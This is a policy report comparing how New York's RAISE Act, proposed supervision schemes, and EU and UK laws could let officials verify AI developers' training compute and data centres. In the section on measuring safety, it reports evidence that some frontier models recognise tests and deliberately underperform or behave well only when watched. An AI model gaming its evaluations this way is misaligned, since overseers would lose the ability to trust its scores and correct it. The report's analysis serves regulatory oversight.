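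There is a decent argument that the subpoena power covers some matters under the RAISE Act. Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 301* gives the superintendent any powers conferred by other state laws, and the RAISE Act lets DIGIT hold a hearing and fine a company over a missing or false disclosure statement. A subpoena for that hearing seems defensible. A subpoena about a company's safety tests would be harder to defend, because the state's Attorney General, rather than DIGIT, brings those cases. The department's fraud unit can act on a reasonable suspicion of misconduct under other laws, but Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 404* limits this to laws that give the superintendent investigatory or enforcement powers. A company would surely contest whether the RAISE Act gives the superintendent such powers beyond disclosure statements.

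Even on the broadest reading, these powers would only let DIGIT subpoena documents and testimony, not send officials into a data centre to count the chips.

DIGIT could learn much more by writing rules. The Act lets it adopt whatever rules are needed to implement the law, consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and decide what else goes into the disclosure statement. So DIGIT could probably require each large developer to list its data centres, the number of chips in each and the number of operations used in every large training run. A right of entry is harder to derive from a power over reporting, and a court might well strike down a rule that created one.

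### Small fines and a small staff

The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The fines cover missing documents, unreported incidents, certain false statements and failures to follow the company's own framework. They apply only to large developers. As Davis Polk notes, the Act bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce this.

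The fines are too small to deter a determined company. In the earlier example, a company gained $200 million by hiding a training run. Even if the state were certain to catch it and imposed the maximum fine for a repeat violation, the company would keep $197 million. Several violations at once might bring a larger total fine, and the scandal might cost the company more than the fine, but the law itself adds little deterrence.

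No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement, but the Act gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a complete statement and no power to suspend a company that has filed one. Bank supervisors can close a bank that is unfit to operate, and a licence for AI developers would give their supervisor a similar power. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

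DIGIT is also very new. Its first full-time employee, the deputy director Marc Gilman, came from the compliance department of a security company, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Governor Hochul announced the hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the Act takes effect. Existing staff of the department were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* on the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua.

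DIGIT will have some help from two other state bodies. On 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit to lead enforcement of the Act and supply technical expertise, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A new state research centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists contributing, will test AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models.

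The Act may not survive in its present form. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

### A permanent team for each company

In March 2025, Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* proposed something much closer to bank supervision. Supervisors would have wide rights to information, and discretion over what to request and how to respond. Wills suggests they should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the release of a frontier model, a power DIGIT does not have.

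Under a fuller version of this idea, known as dedicated continuous supervision, the supervisor would receive information all the time, instead of mainly when a company releases a model. Each company would also have its own permanent team of officials to supervise it.

The team could ask for any evidence that the company's own safety staff use, or ought to use. This might include logs of a model's outputs, the written reasoning it generates before answering, and a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. If necessary, the team could study the model's weights. It might need the training data to check whether someone had tampered with it, but it would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

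On most days, officials would read regular reports, meet managers and watch automated feeds from the company's monitoring systems, possibly including data on chip use. They would mainly judge whether the company manages its risks properly, as bank examiners do. If something looked wrong, they would investigate further, for instance by trying to repeat a safety test that had produced a surprising result.

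The team would not have to be based in the company's offices. Supporters of the proposal expect AI supervision to resemble bank supervision, nearly all of which can be done remotely, rather than nuclear inspection, which happens at the plant because the danger is physical. They make an exception for work on model weights, which they think officials should do at the company so that there is no second copy to steal. This arrangement is sensible for supervising models but less obviously right for supervising a data centre, where officials may need to know how many chips are in the building.

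Supporters give three reasons why an industry might need such intensive oversight:

- *Gaming.* Companies learn to satisfy a predictable report without reducing the risk behind it. They find it harder to prepare for a supervisor who can ask for anything.
- *Complexity.* A large company is difficult to understand from outside, so officials need years of experience with that particular company.
- *Speed.* If safety can deteriorate between scheduled checks, scheduled checks will miss it. A company may face its worst risks while it uses a new model internally, months before a release prompts a review.

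The supporters add two conditions that make this supervision affordable: the potential harm must be very large, and there must be few companies to supervise. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Fed gives its fullest supervision to eight banking groups. The supporters count only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI.

The argument about speed is the strongest of these, and the two-day run on Silicon Valley Bank supports it. The argument about gaming is weaker. Supporters admit they do not know which features make an industry prone to it, though AI companies have enough money at stake. They also concede that nuclear power and banking may be supervised intensively for political reasons, such as public fear of accidents, rather than because it works best. The study by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser is better evidence than the analogy with those industries, because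 it found that banks with more supervision took less risk and grew just as fast.

Supervision on this scale would cost little compared with the industry's revenue, though hiring people with the right skills would probably be harder than paying for them. The New York Fed assigned about 20 people to each of its largest firms. Doing the same for five AI developers would take 100 people. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, which may be too low for people who understand frontier models, they would cost $25 million a year. That is more than twice New York's budget for the RAISE Act, but only $5 million per company, or 1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

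### Secrets, capture and leaks

A company can still hide things from a resident team, because it prepares most of the documents that officials read and its executives can talk in private. Supporters argue that evasion would be worse under any other form of regulation, because no other regulator has as much access or as many staff to use it. They add that a company caught hiding something can expect longer and more expensive investigations, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

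This answer holds when the alternative is a regulator that only reads reports, such as DIGIT. It is weaker when the alternative is a tool that gets information from other sources. An engineer can report a secret training run, and an inspector can find an undeclared hall of chips, even if the company left them out of its files. A permanent team would make better use of such tips than an office with no right to follow them up, but it would not replace them.

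Supporters accept that supervision makes regulatory capture worse. Wills recommends the remedies familiar from banking, and suggests that several agencies share the work so that a company would have to capture them all. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank is a reason for caution about sharing the work, because three authorities had a say in the memorandum that the bank never received. Officials would also have few AI companies to compare. If they reviewed the same question across five developers, they could detect a lenient judgement only if the other four judgements were sound.

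Wills also warns that every official with access to a company's models is another person a spy might target, which is why the weights would stay on the company's premises. Wills's other concern is that politicians may gradually make the supervisor responsible for other AI issues, such as privacy and discrimination, until it neglects its original job. Supporters would give those issues to other agencies, but they admit that this would be hard to do.

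### Buffers modelled on bank capital

Supervisors with wide discretion may fail to use it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes making some of their decisions automatic. It argues that AI regulation has two gaps that banking had before the 2008 crisis: discovering a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and checking companies one by one can miss a danger building up across all of them. Regulation aimed at the second gap is called macro-prudential.

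Mehta's proposal covers models that companies use internally. Companies, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to specialists with an agreed response plan. In the United States, the coordinator might be the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, with technical help from the government's AI testing centre, CAISI. Neither has the legal power to demand such reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

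Three numbers would then determine how strictly a company had to control each model. The first is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, which estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the compute used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. A model with no access to anything would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for R above a certain level of capability.

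The next number, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, measures how much time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. For each group of testers, the formula multiplies the hours worked, h, by a weight for independence, i, and a weight for access, a. It then adds up the results:

CRTH = Σ (h × i × a).

Testers with full access to the model's internals get an access weight of 1, and those who can only send the model questions get 0.2. Finally, an Alignment Robustness Score from 0 to 1 measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

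Mehta works through a hypothetical research assistant used by about 400 of a company's staff. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its autonomy is about 0.70, but the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is about 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to a system that feeds into the company's products. The middle estimates give

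ECAR = 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

The regulator would use the upper ends of the ranges instead:

ECAR = 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25.

If the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, the model is in it only because the ranges are wide. This is clever because a company that reveals less faces stricter rules, and the regulator does not have to prove that the company is hiding anything.

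The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing. The model has had fewer:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore restrict the model's network access, block it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The company must also pay for more independent testing. The thresholds and weights are illustrative, and Mehta would set the real ones through the pilot.

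The weights need that work. The company is 412 weighted hours short, which it could make up with about 840 more hours from the contractor or 1,370 from its own staff. It could even reach 1,000 weighted hours without any outside testers if its own staff worked 3,333 hours. That is roughly a year's work for two people, a trivial expense for a frontier developer. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help, but requiring a minimum share of independent testing would be simpler.

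Requirements would also rise across the industry when AI advanced quickly, and relax when it slowed. The main signal would be the recent growth of ECAR across the leading companies. This signal is flawed because autonomy is measured against the industry's most autonomous system. If that system became twice as autonomous, the research assistant's upper estimate would fall from 0.85 to 0.425 and its ECAR to 3.2 × 10^25, so it would leave the strictest tier without having changed. If every company's models became more autonomous together, A would not change. Mehta regards the moving scale as appropriate for macro-prudential purposes, but it hides the shared increases that such a regime is supposed to detect. A fixed scale would be safer, although the proposal partly compensates by also tracking dangerous-capability tests and benchmark results.

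### What does an AI buffer absorb?

A bank's capital absorbs losses before its depositors lose anything. Mehta's buffers instead consist of extra testing time, audits and restrictions on the model, none of which would compensate anyone if the model caused a disaster. A cash reserve or compulsory insurance might, but the proposal includes neither.

Mehta recognises several limits to the comparison with banks. No accounting identity lets an auditor check a model's capability the way they would check a balance sheet. Markets do not constantly reprice an AI company's risk, and AI develops over weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. Central banks can lend to a failing bank, but nobody can do anything equivalent once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of bank rules but not their form.

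That reply is only half convincing, because the central function of capital is to absorb losses. But capital rules also make risk expensive and oblige the supervisor to act when a ratio falls too low. The AI buffers do both. They most resemble prompt corrective action, the rule that restricts a bank as its capital falls. The delays at Silicon Valley Bank show why a rule that forces a response is valuable even if it absorbs no losses, though "buffer" is a misleading name for it.

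### Can anyone measure safety well enough?

A forced response depends on the accuracy of the number that triggers it. Bank capital is far easier to measure than AI safety, yet the capital rules still failed to capture Silicon Valley Bank's losses on its bonds. Banks have also chosen favourable assumptions in their own risk models, so international rules now require a bank that uses such models to report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

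The robustness score is the most doubtful of the three numbers. It measures whether a model behaves consistently in tests, and Mehta cites evidence that some frontier models recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test would get an excellent score. ECAR is weak because it depends on judgement. Two reasonable evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model's autonomy is 0.5 or 0.8, and in the example that choice decides the tier.

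Mehta proposes three remedies for gaming. Trained evaluators would all use standard tables to assign autonomy and reach. Companies would publish both their own figure and the standard one, so that everyone could see the gap. Auditors could check the inputs, with penalties for serious misreporting. Mehta also considers the objection that the ratios may bring only "the appearance of rigour" and so give false assurance, and replies that the numbers are a first attempt at measurement, which the pilot is meant to correct or refute.

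Supporters of dedicated supervision agree that nobody has an accepted measure of a model's safety, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that officials need more room for judgement and fewer fixed formulas. Each side has identified a weakness in the other's approach, since formulas fail when they omit a risk and officials relying on judgement fail when they wait for certainty before acting.

A workable regime would probably use the numbers to set a minimum response, such as a freeze on new users, that supervisors could strengthen but not waive. Mehta's proposal partly does this by allowing controls to tighten immediately after a dangerous test result. Until the pilot has been run, though, it would be rash to clear a model on the basis of a robustness score of 0.76 if it worried the people examining it.

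### What each regime would learn about a company's own data centre

None of the three was designed to check how a company uses its own chips, but they differ greatly in how much they would reveal.

| Regime | Information about the data centre | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as it stands | Nothing specific; risk summaries may mention models running there | Possibly by subpoena |
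| Dedicated continuous supervision | Anything officials request, potentially including live data on chip use | Through documents, interviews and access to company systems |
| Mehta's buffers | Compute used to train each reported model, plus its access controls and monitoring | Through audits of the reported figures |

Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT would have to learn from the press that the data centre existed. Hochul has imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centres in New York, so new ones will be in other states for now. A New York official would have no obvious right to enter them, even under a stronger Act.

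Mehta's proposal asks for the number that matters most, the training compute, and then takes the company's word for it. In the worked example, autonomy and reach have ranges to allow for doubt, but compute is a single disclosed figure. Suppose the company understated it by 25%, at 2.25 × 10^26. Even with the cautious estimates of autonomy and reach, ECAR would be

2.25 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 4.8 × 10^25,

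and the model would escape the strictest tier. A company that rented its chips would risk contradiction by its supplier's bills. A company with its own data centre would not.

The proposal could address this problem by applying its own principle that secrecy should count against a company. A compute figure that no outsider can confirm would then also have a range. Its upper end could be the most that the company's chips could have produced in the time available, which would give the company a reason to open its logs. But the regulator would need to know how many chips the company had, and a company willing to understate its training compute could understate that number too.

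Dedicated supervisors could compare the compute figure with chip logs, electricity bills and what several engineers told them, which would make it much harder for the company to keep a lie consistent. But they would still rely mostly on records the company had produced about sites it had disclosed.

Such access also creates dangers. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or to punish companies that fell out of political favour. To guard against this, Mehta proposes legal limits on the use of the data, court review and an expiry date for the whole regime unless legislators renew it. A live feed from every frontier data centre would need those protections even more than the reports, because it would show the government, or anyone who broke into its systems, when each company was training its next model.

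## European and British powers over cloud and data centre operators

Unlike New York's new office, several European authorities can send people into a data centre. European Union (EU) law lets officials enter a cloud company's premises, and Britain is close to giving its communications regulator a similar power over data centres. Most of these laws exist to keep banks, hospitals and other services running, so they focus on the harm an outage would do to a data centre's customers. They differ in how they treat a company that uses its data centre only for itself and so has no such customers.

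### Cloud suppliers to banks

Banks and insurers in the EU run much of their business on computers owned by a few technology companies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts the most important of these suppliers under direct oversight. Three EU authorities share this oversight: EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets.

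They start from the financial firms' own paperwork. Every firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and the authorities collect these registers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then assess how critical each supplier is. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the method as prescriptive. It has four criteria:

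- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are;
- whether they rely on it for critical functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

A supplier that meets the test has six weeks to object before the authorities decide.

On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical ICT suppliers under DORA. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and several data centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list.

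Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles, sets out the overseer's powers. The overseer can demand documents, examine records and summon the supplier's representatives to explain them. Its officials can enter any of the supplier's business premises and seal rooms or records during an inspection. They must give reasonable notice unless there is an emergency or a warning would make the inspection useless. The overseer also checks the physical security of data centres.

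If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can charge it as much as 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the penalty could reach €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

The overseer has less power to get weaknesses fixed. It can only recommend that a supplier fix them, and the daily penalty does not apply to a supplier that ignores the recommendation. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the supplier. That is a serious threat to a cloud company, but it works only if the company has outside customers to lose.

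DORA also limits inspections outside the EU. The overseer can inspect a site in the United States only if the site serves EU financial firms, the supplier consents and the US authorities do not object. The law generally requires the overseer to publish penalties but not inspections, so the public might hear of an inspection only if a supplier was penalised for resisting it.

### Why DORA exempts suppliers inside a financial group

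Many banks have a subsidiary that runs their computers. The authorities cannot designate such a company as critical, because DORA exempts "ICT intra-group service providers" (ICT is information and communications technology), according to Article 31 as reproduced by Springlex (2022). According to the definition in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, the company must belong to a financial group and mainly serve financial firms within it.

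The exemption makes sense because a bank supervisor already oversees the group. If the subsidiary's computers are unreliable, the supervisor can raise this with the bank, which has to manage the risk whoever runs them. DORA's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) state that a bank may have more control over a company in its own group. But services from inside the group are not automatically less risky, according to the recitals, so the bank's own duties under DORA still apply.

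An AI developer with its own data centre resembles a bank with a computing subsidiary, but it has no prudential supervisor. An AI law that copied DORA's exemption would therefore remove the check on the data centre without providing one on the parent company. A similar exemption would be much easier to defend if AI developers were under the kind of continuous supervision Wills proposes.

AI developers do not currently need the exemption, because DORA applies to a technology company only if it supplies financial firms. A developer that sold its models to enough banks could become a critical supplier, but inspections would still cover only the systems that contribute to its services for financial firms. For example, the overseer can inspect the machines behind Google Cloud's banking services, but would have no obvious right to inspect a separate data hall where Google was training its next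 model.

### Britain's regime for suppliers to finance

Britain has a similar scheme under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators then oversee those services. They can make rules for the company, give it directions, demand information and commission an expert's report. Their investigators can enter its premises under a warrant.

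The choice of suppliers is more political than under DORA, because a minister's department decides instead of the regulators. It has also been slower, as the Treasury had not designated any suppliers a year after the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025.

The strongest sanction is to restrict or ban the company's sales to financial firms. Like DORA's last resort, this would not affect a company that sells nothing to those firms. The Treasury also could not designate such a company.

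### The 10-megawatt rule for in-house data centres

Another British measure, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), does cover in-house data centres by name. It would amend regulations from 2018 to add data centres to the essential services, such as energy and water, whose operators must protect their computer systems and report serious incidents.

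Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a commercial data centre would be regulated at 1 megawatt of "rated IT load", and an "enterprise" data centre, which an organisation runs solely for its own computing needs, at 10 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* defines rated IT load as the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that the enterprise threshold is higher because an outage at a smaller company's own data centre is less likely to affect services that many people use.

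Even the higher threshold is low for AI. An H100 chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a 10-megawatt site could power about 7,700 of them. At 34% of their peak speed, these chips would need

10^26 ÷ (7,700 × 10^15 × 0.34) ≈ 3.8 × 10^7 seconds, or about 440 days,

to perform 10^26 operations. Newer chips do more work per watt and would finish sooner, but few developers would want to train a frontier model on so small a site. The Bill would therefore cover practically any British data centre that mattered for frontier training. It hardly matters whether a site that also answers chatbot users' questions counts as commercial or in-house, because it would pass both thresholds.

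Officials could also regulate some smaller sites. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that capacity is a proxy for how essential a data centre is, and that a smaller one could still come under the law as a critical supplier to an essential service (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). An AI company's private cluster supplies no such service, so this power would not help them regulate a developer that split its chips among small buildings.

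The communications regulator, Ofcom, would oversee data centres. The 2018 regulations already let inspectors enter an operator's premises at any reasonable time, without first suspecting a breach, if they have reason to think this is necessary or helpful. But the inspection must be to check whether the operator meets its security duties. Inspectors could examine the locks, backup power and network defences. They would presumably also see any large collection of AI chips, but the Bill would give them no basis for asking what the chips were being used to train.

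Ofcom would still learn which companies run large data centres in Britain and how much power the sites can draw, which sets an upper limit on the number of chips. That is more than New York's RAISE Act requires companies to tell the state. The main gap is geographical. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), reports that Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity in total. OpenAI's planned site in Georgia alone would have 3.2 gigawatts. The briefing adds that the government expects Britain to need about 6 gigawatts by 2030 and has designated five zones that can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts, so the Bill may matter more in a few years.

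Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that serve only as infrastructure for another regulated digital service. Mondaq explains that a cloud company could otherwise face two sets of duties for the same operations. The complaint is reasonable, but a loosely worded exclusion could remove a whole building from Ofcom's oversight even if the company uses it to train its own models as well as to serve customers.

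The Bill was not yet law at the end of November 2026. On 16 November, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that a major vote was eight days away. After a cyberattack on the welfare department later that month, the government still planned to pass the Bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

### A late addition on AI agents

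On 19 October 2026 the UK government proposed an amendment that would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting the industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagree about how far the new power would go. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power for the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

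If Smith is right, this would be the first British power of inspection aimed at AI developers. British officials would still need American cooperation to enter a building in Texas. As Miller reads the clause, a company could hide a large training run without triggering it, because nothing would have gone visibly wrong. Miller also notes that reporting near misses would be voluntary.

### In-house data centres under NIS2

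NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, takes the opposite approach to the British Bill. It covers companies that provide data centre services, but recital 35 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The exclusion has no size limit, so even a 500-megawatt in-house site falls outside the data centre services category.

The company itself may still come under NIS2 if it provides a cloud service, search engine or social network, which the directive also covers. It must then secure the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those that serve its customers. Google and Meta are covered in this way, including their in-house computers. An AI developer that sells access to its models online probably counts as a cloud company, because the directive treats software that customers use remotely as cloud computing. A laboratory that sold nothing and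 ran its own chips would probably be outside the directive altogether.

Under NIS2, national authorities can make on-site inspections, including random checks, of entities classed as essential, such as large cloud companies. They need some sign of a breach before inspecting entities in a less critical class, which includes social networks. According to Springlex (2022), DORA's recitals describe its oversight of cloud companies as complementary to NIS2 supervision, so a large cloud company may face both.

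Enforcement varies by country because NIS2 works through national laws, which were due in October 2024. The Dutch law took effect only on 15 August 2026 and applies to about 8,100 organisations, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). France's National Assembly passed its version at first reading on 17 November 2026. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that a joint committee of both chambers must still consider the text and that the French cybersecurity agency will phase in its checks over two years.

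### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models directly and gives the European Commission, which acts mainly through its AI Office, sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. These rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will.

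The Commission can begin by requesting documents under Article 91, which Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces. These include the technical file that the developer must keep, which for a model with systemic risk must state how much compute was used in training. The Commission can also request any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could well include logs of chip use. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement, because the AI Office can judge little else without reliable information.

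The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the company to learn how they test its models and prepare for the next evaluation. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

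Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A developer that disobeys can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €36.5 billion of turnover, the maximum is about €1.1 billion.

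These are strong powers over a model, but none of them lets officials enter a building. The July regulation comes closest, because the Commission may request access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. Article 92 provides for access through software interfaces and other "technical means and tools", which suggests remote access, so any argument that the Commission could visit the data centre looks weak. The wording also concerns the machines that host the finished model, which may be in a different country from the machines that trained it.

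### The entry power added in July 2026

EU legislators added a right of entry to another part of the Act in the same month. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, inserted a new Article 75a, which lets AI Office officials enter an operator's business premises, land or property in the EU. They can examine and copy data in any form, question staff and seal rooms or records. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a court's permission for an inspection, the court may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but it may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

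A company that refuses an inspection ordered by a formal decision faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For the company with €100 million of turnover a day, the maximum is €5 million a day, five times the maximum under DORA. At that rate, it would pay €200 million after 40 days, roughly what the hypothetical company in the deterrence example gained by hiding a training run. Article 75a also lets the AI Office act on a complaint, so a tip from an employee, perhaps through the EU's channel for AI whistleblowers, could lead to an inspection.

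The new power covers AI systems, which the Act treats separately from AI models. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The AI Office can inspect a company whose system runs on a model from the same corporate group, with some exceptions for fields such as policing and finance. It can also inspect companies whose systems are part of very large online platforms or search engines. These two categories cover the best-known products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The amendment did not change Articles 91 to 93, so the Commission's powers to investigate models still do not include a right to enter premises.

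Officials' power to enter premises may work better against data centres that AI developers run themselves than against rented ones. The power covers premises "of the operator concerned", meaning the company behind the AI system. A developer's own data centre in the EU clearly qualifies. A cloud company's building where the developer only rents chips less clearly does, because the cloud company may have no part in the AI system.

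If AI Office officials inspecting a chatbot came across chip logs that contradicted the developer's technical file, they could probably use the logs to check how much compute went into the underlying model. Article 75a allows the Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include the rules on models. However, officials have to announce the subject and purpose of each inspection, and a company would have good grounds to challenge a chatbot inspection that was really about the model.

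For now, these inspectors also have few rules to enforce. The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Inspectors can already check for banned practices and for compliance with some transparency duties, but these rules have little to do with large training runs.

The most important gap is internal use. The AI Act mainly regulates models and systems once a company puts them on the EU market or into service there, and it exempts research and development before that point. Under its recitals, a model used purely for a company's internal processes generally does not count as being on the market, provided that the company does not need it to supply a product or service to others and its use does not affect people's rights. A developer that trained a model in its own data centre in Sweden and used it only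 to speed up its research might therefore have no obligations to the Commission for that model. Article 75a would also not let officials enter a data centre in Texas, even if the model trained there were for sale in Europe.

The table compares the laws as they apply to an AI company's own data centre.

| Law | Purpose | Power to enter | Coverage of self-operated data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Keep financial firms running | Yes, but outside the EU only with consent | Only systems that help serve financial firms |
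| UK critical third parties regime | Protect financial stability | Under a warrant | Only if the company supplies financial firms |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Secure essential services | Yes, to check security | Yes, from 10 megawatts |
| NIS2 | Improve cybersecurity | Yes, through national authorities | Excluded as data centres, but covered if the company provides another listed service |
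| AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Control risks from general-purpose models | No | Through the model only, and probably not if its use is purely internal |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Enforce the rules on AI systems | Yes, within the EU | Yes, if the company's own AI system is covered |

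## Whistleblower laws for AI staff and the record of paid reporting

A right to enter a data centre is of little use to officials who do not know the data centre exists. Employees can tell them, but those who report their employer risk their careers and, at an AI company, often a large sum of money.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He stood to lose nearly $2 million of shares if he refused. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes their main complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws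 focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

### What a whistleblower law has to settle

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, lists their main parts: the people and disclosures they protect, the channels for reporting, the remedies for retaliation, and the duties of employers and agencies. Some laws also reward whistleblowers.

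For AI, the most important choice is probably which disclosures to protect. A law may cover only reports of lawbreaking, as in most American states, or also reports of dangers that no law forbids. It must also set how sure the employee has to be. The usual test is reasonable belief, which protects a mistaken report if the employee had sensible grounds for it.

The burden of proof often decides whether the protection works, because employers rarely admit why they dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. California deals with this by splitting the burden. An employee must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have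 dismissed her anyway.

### Who is a "covered employee" in California?

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, added whistleblower protections for their staff to the state's Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, these protect "covered employees" who reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. A developer may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

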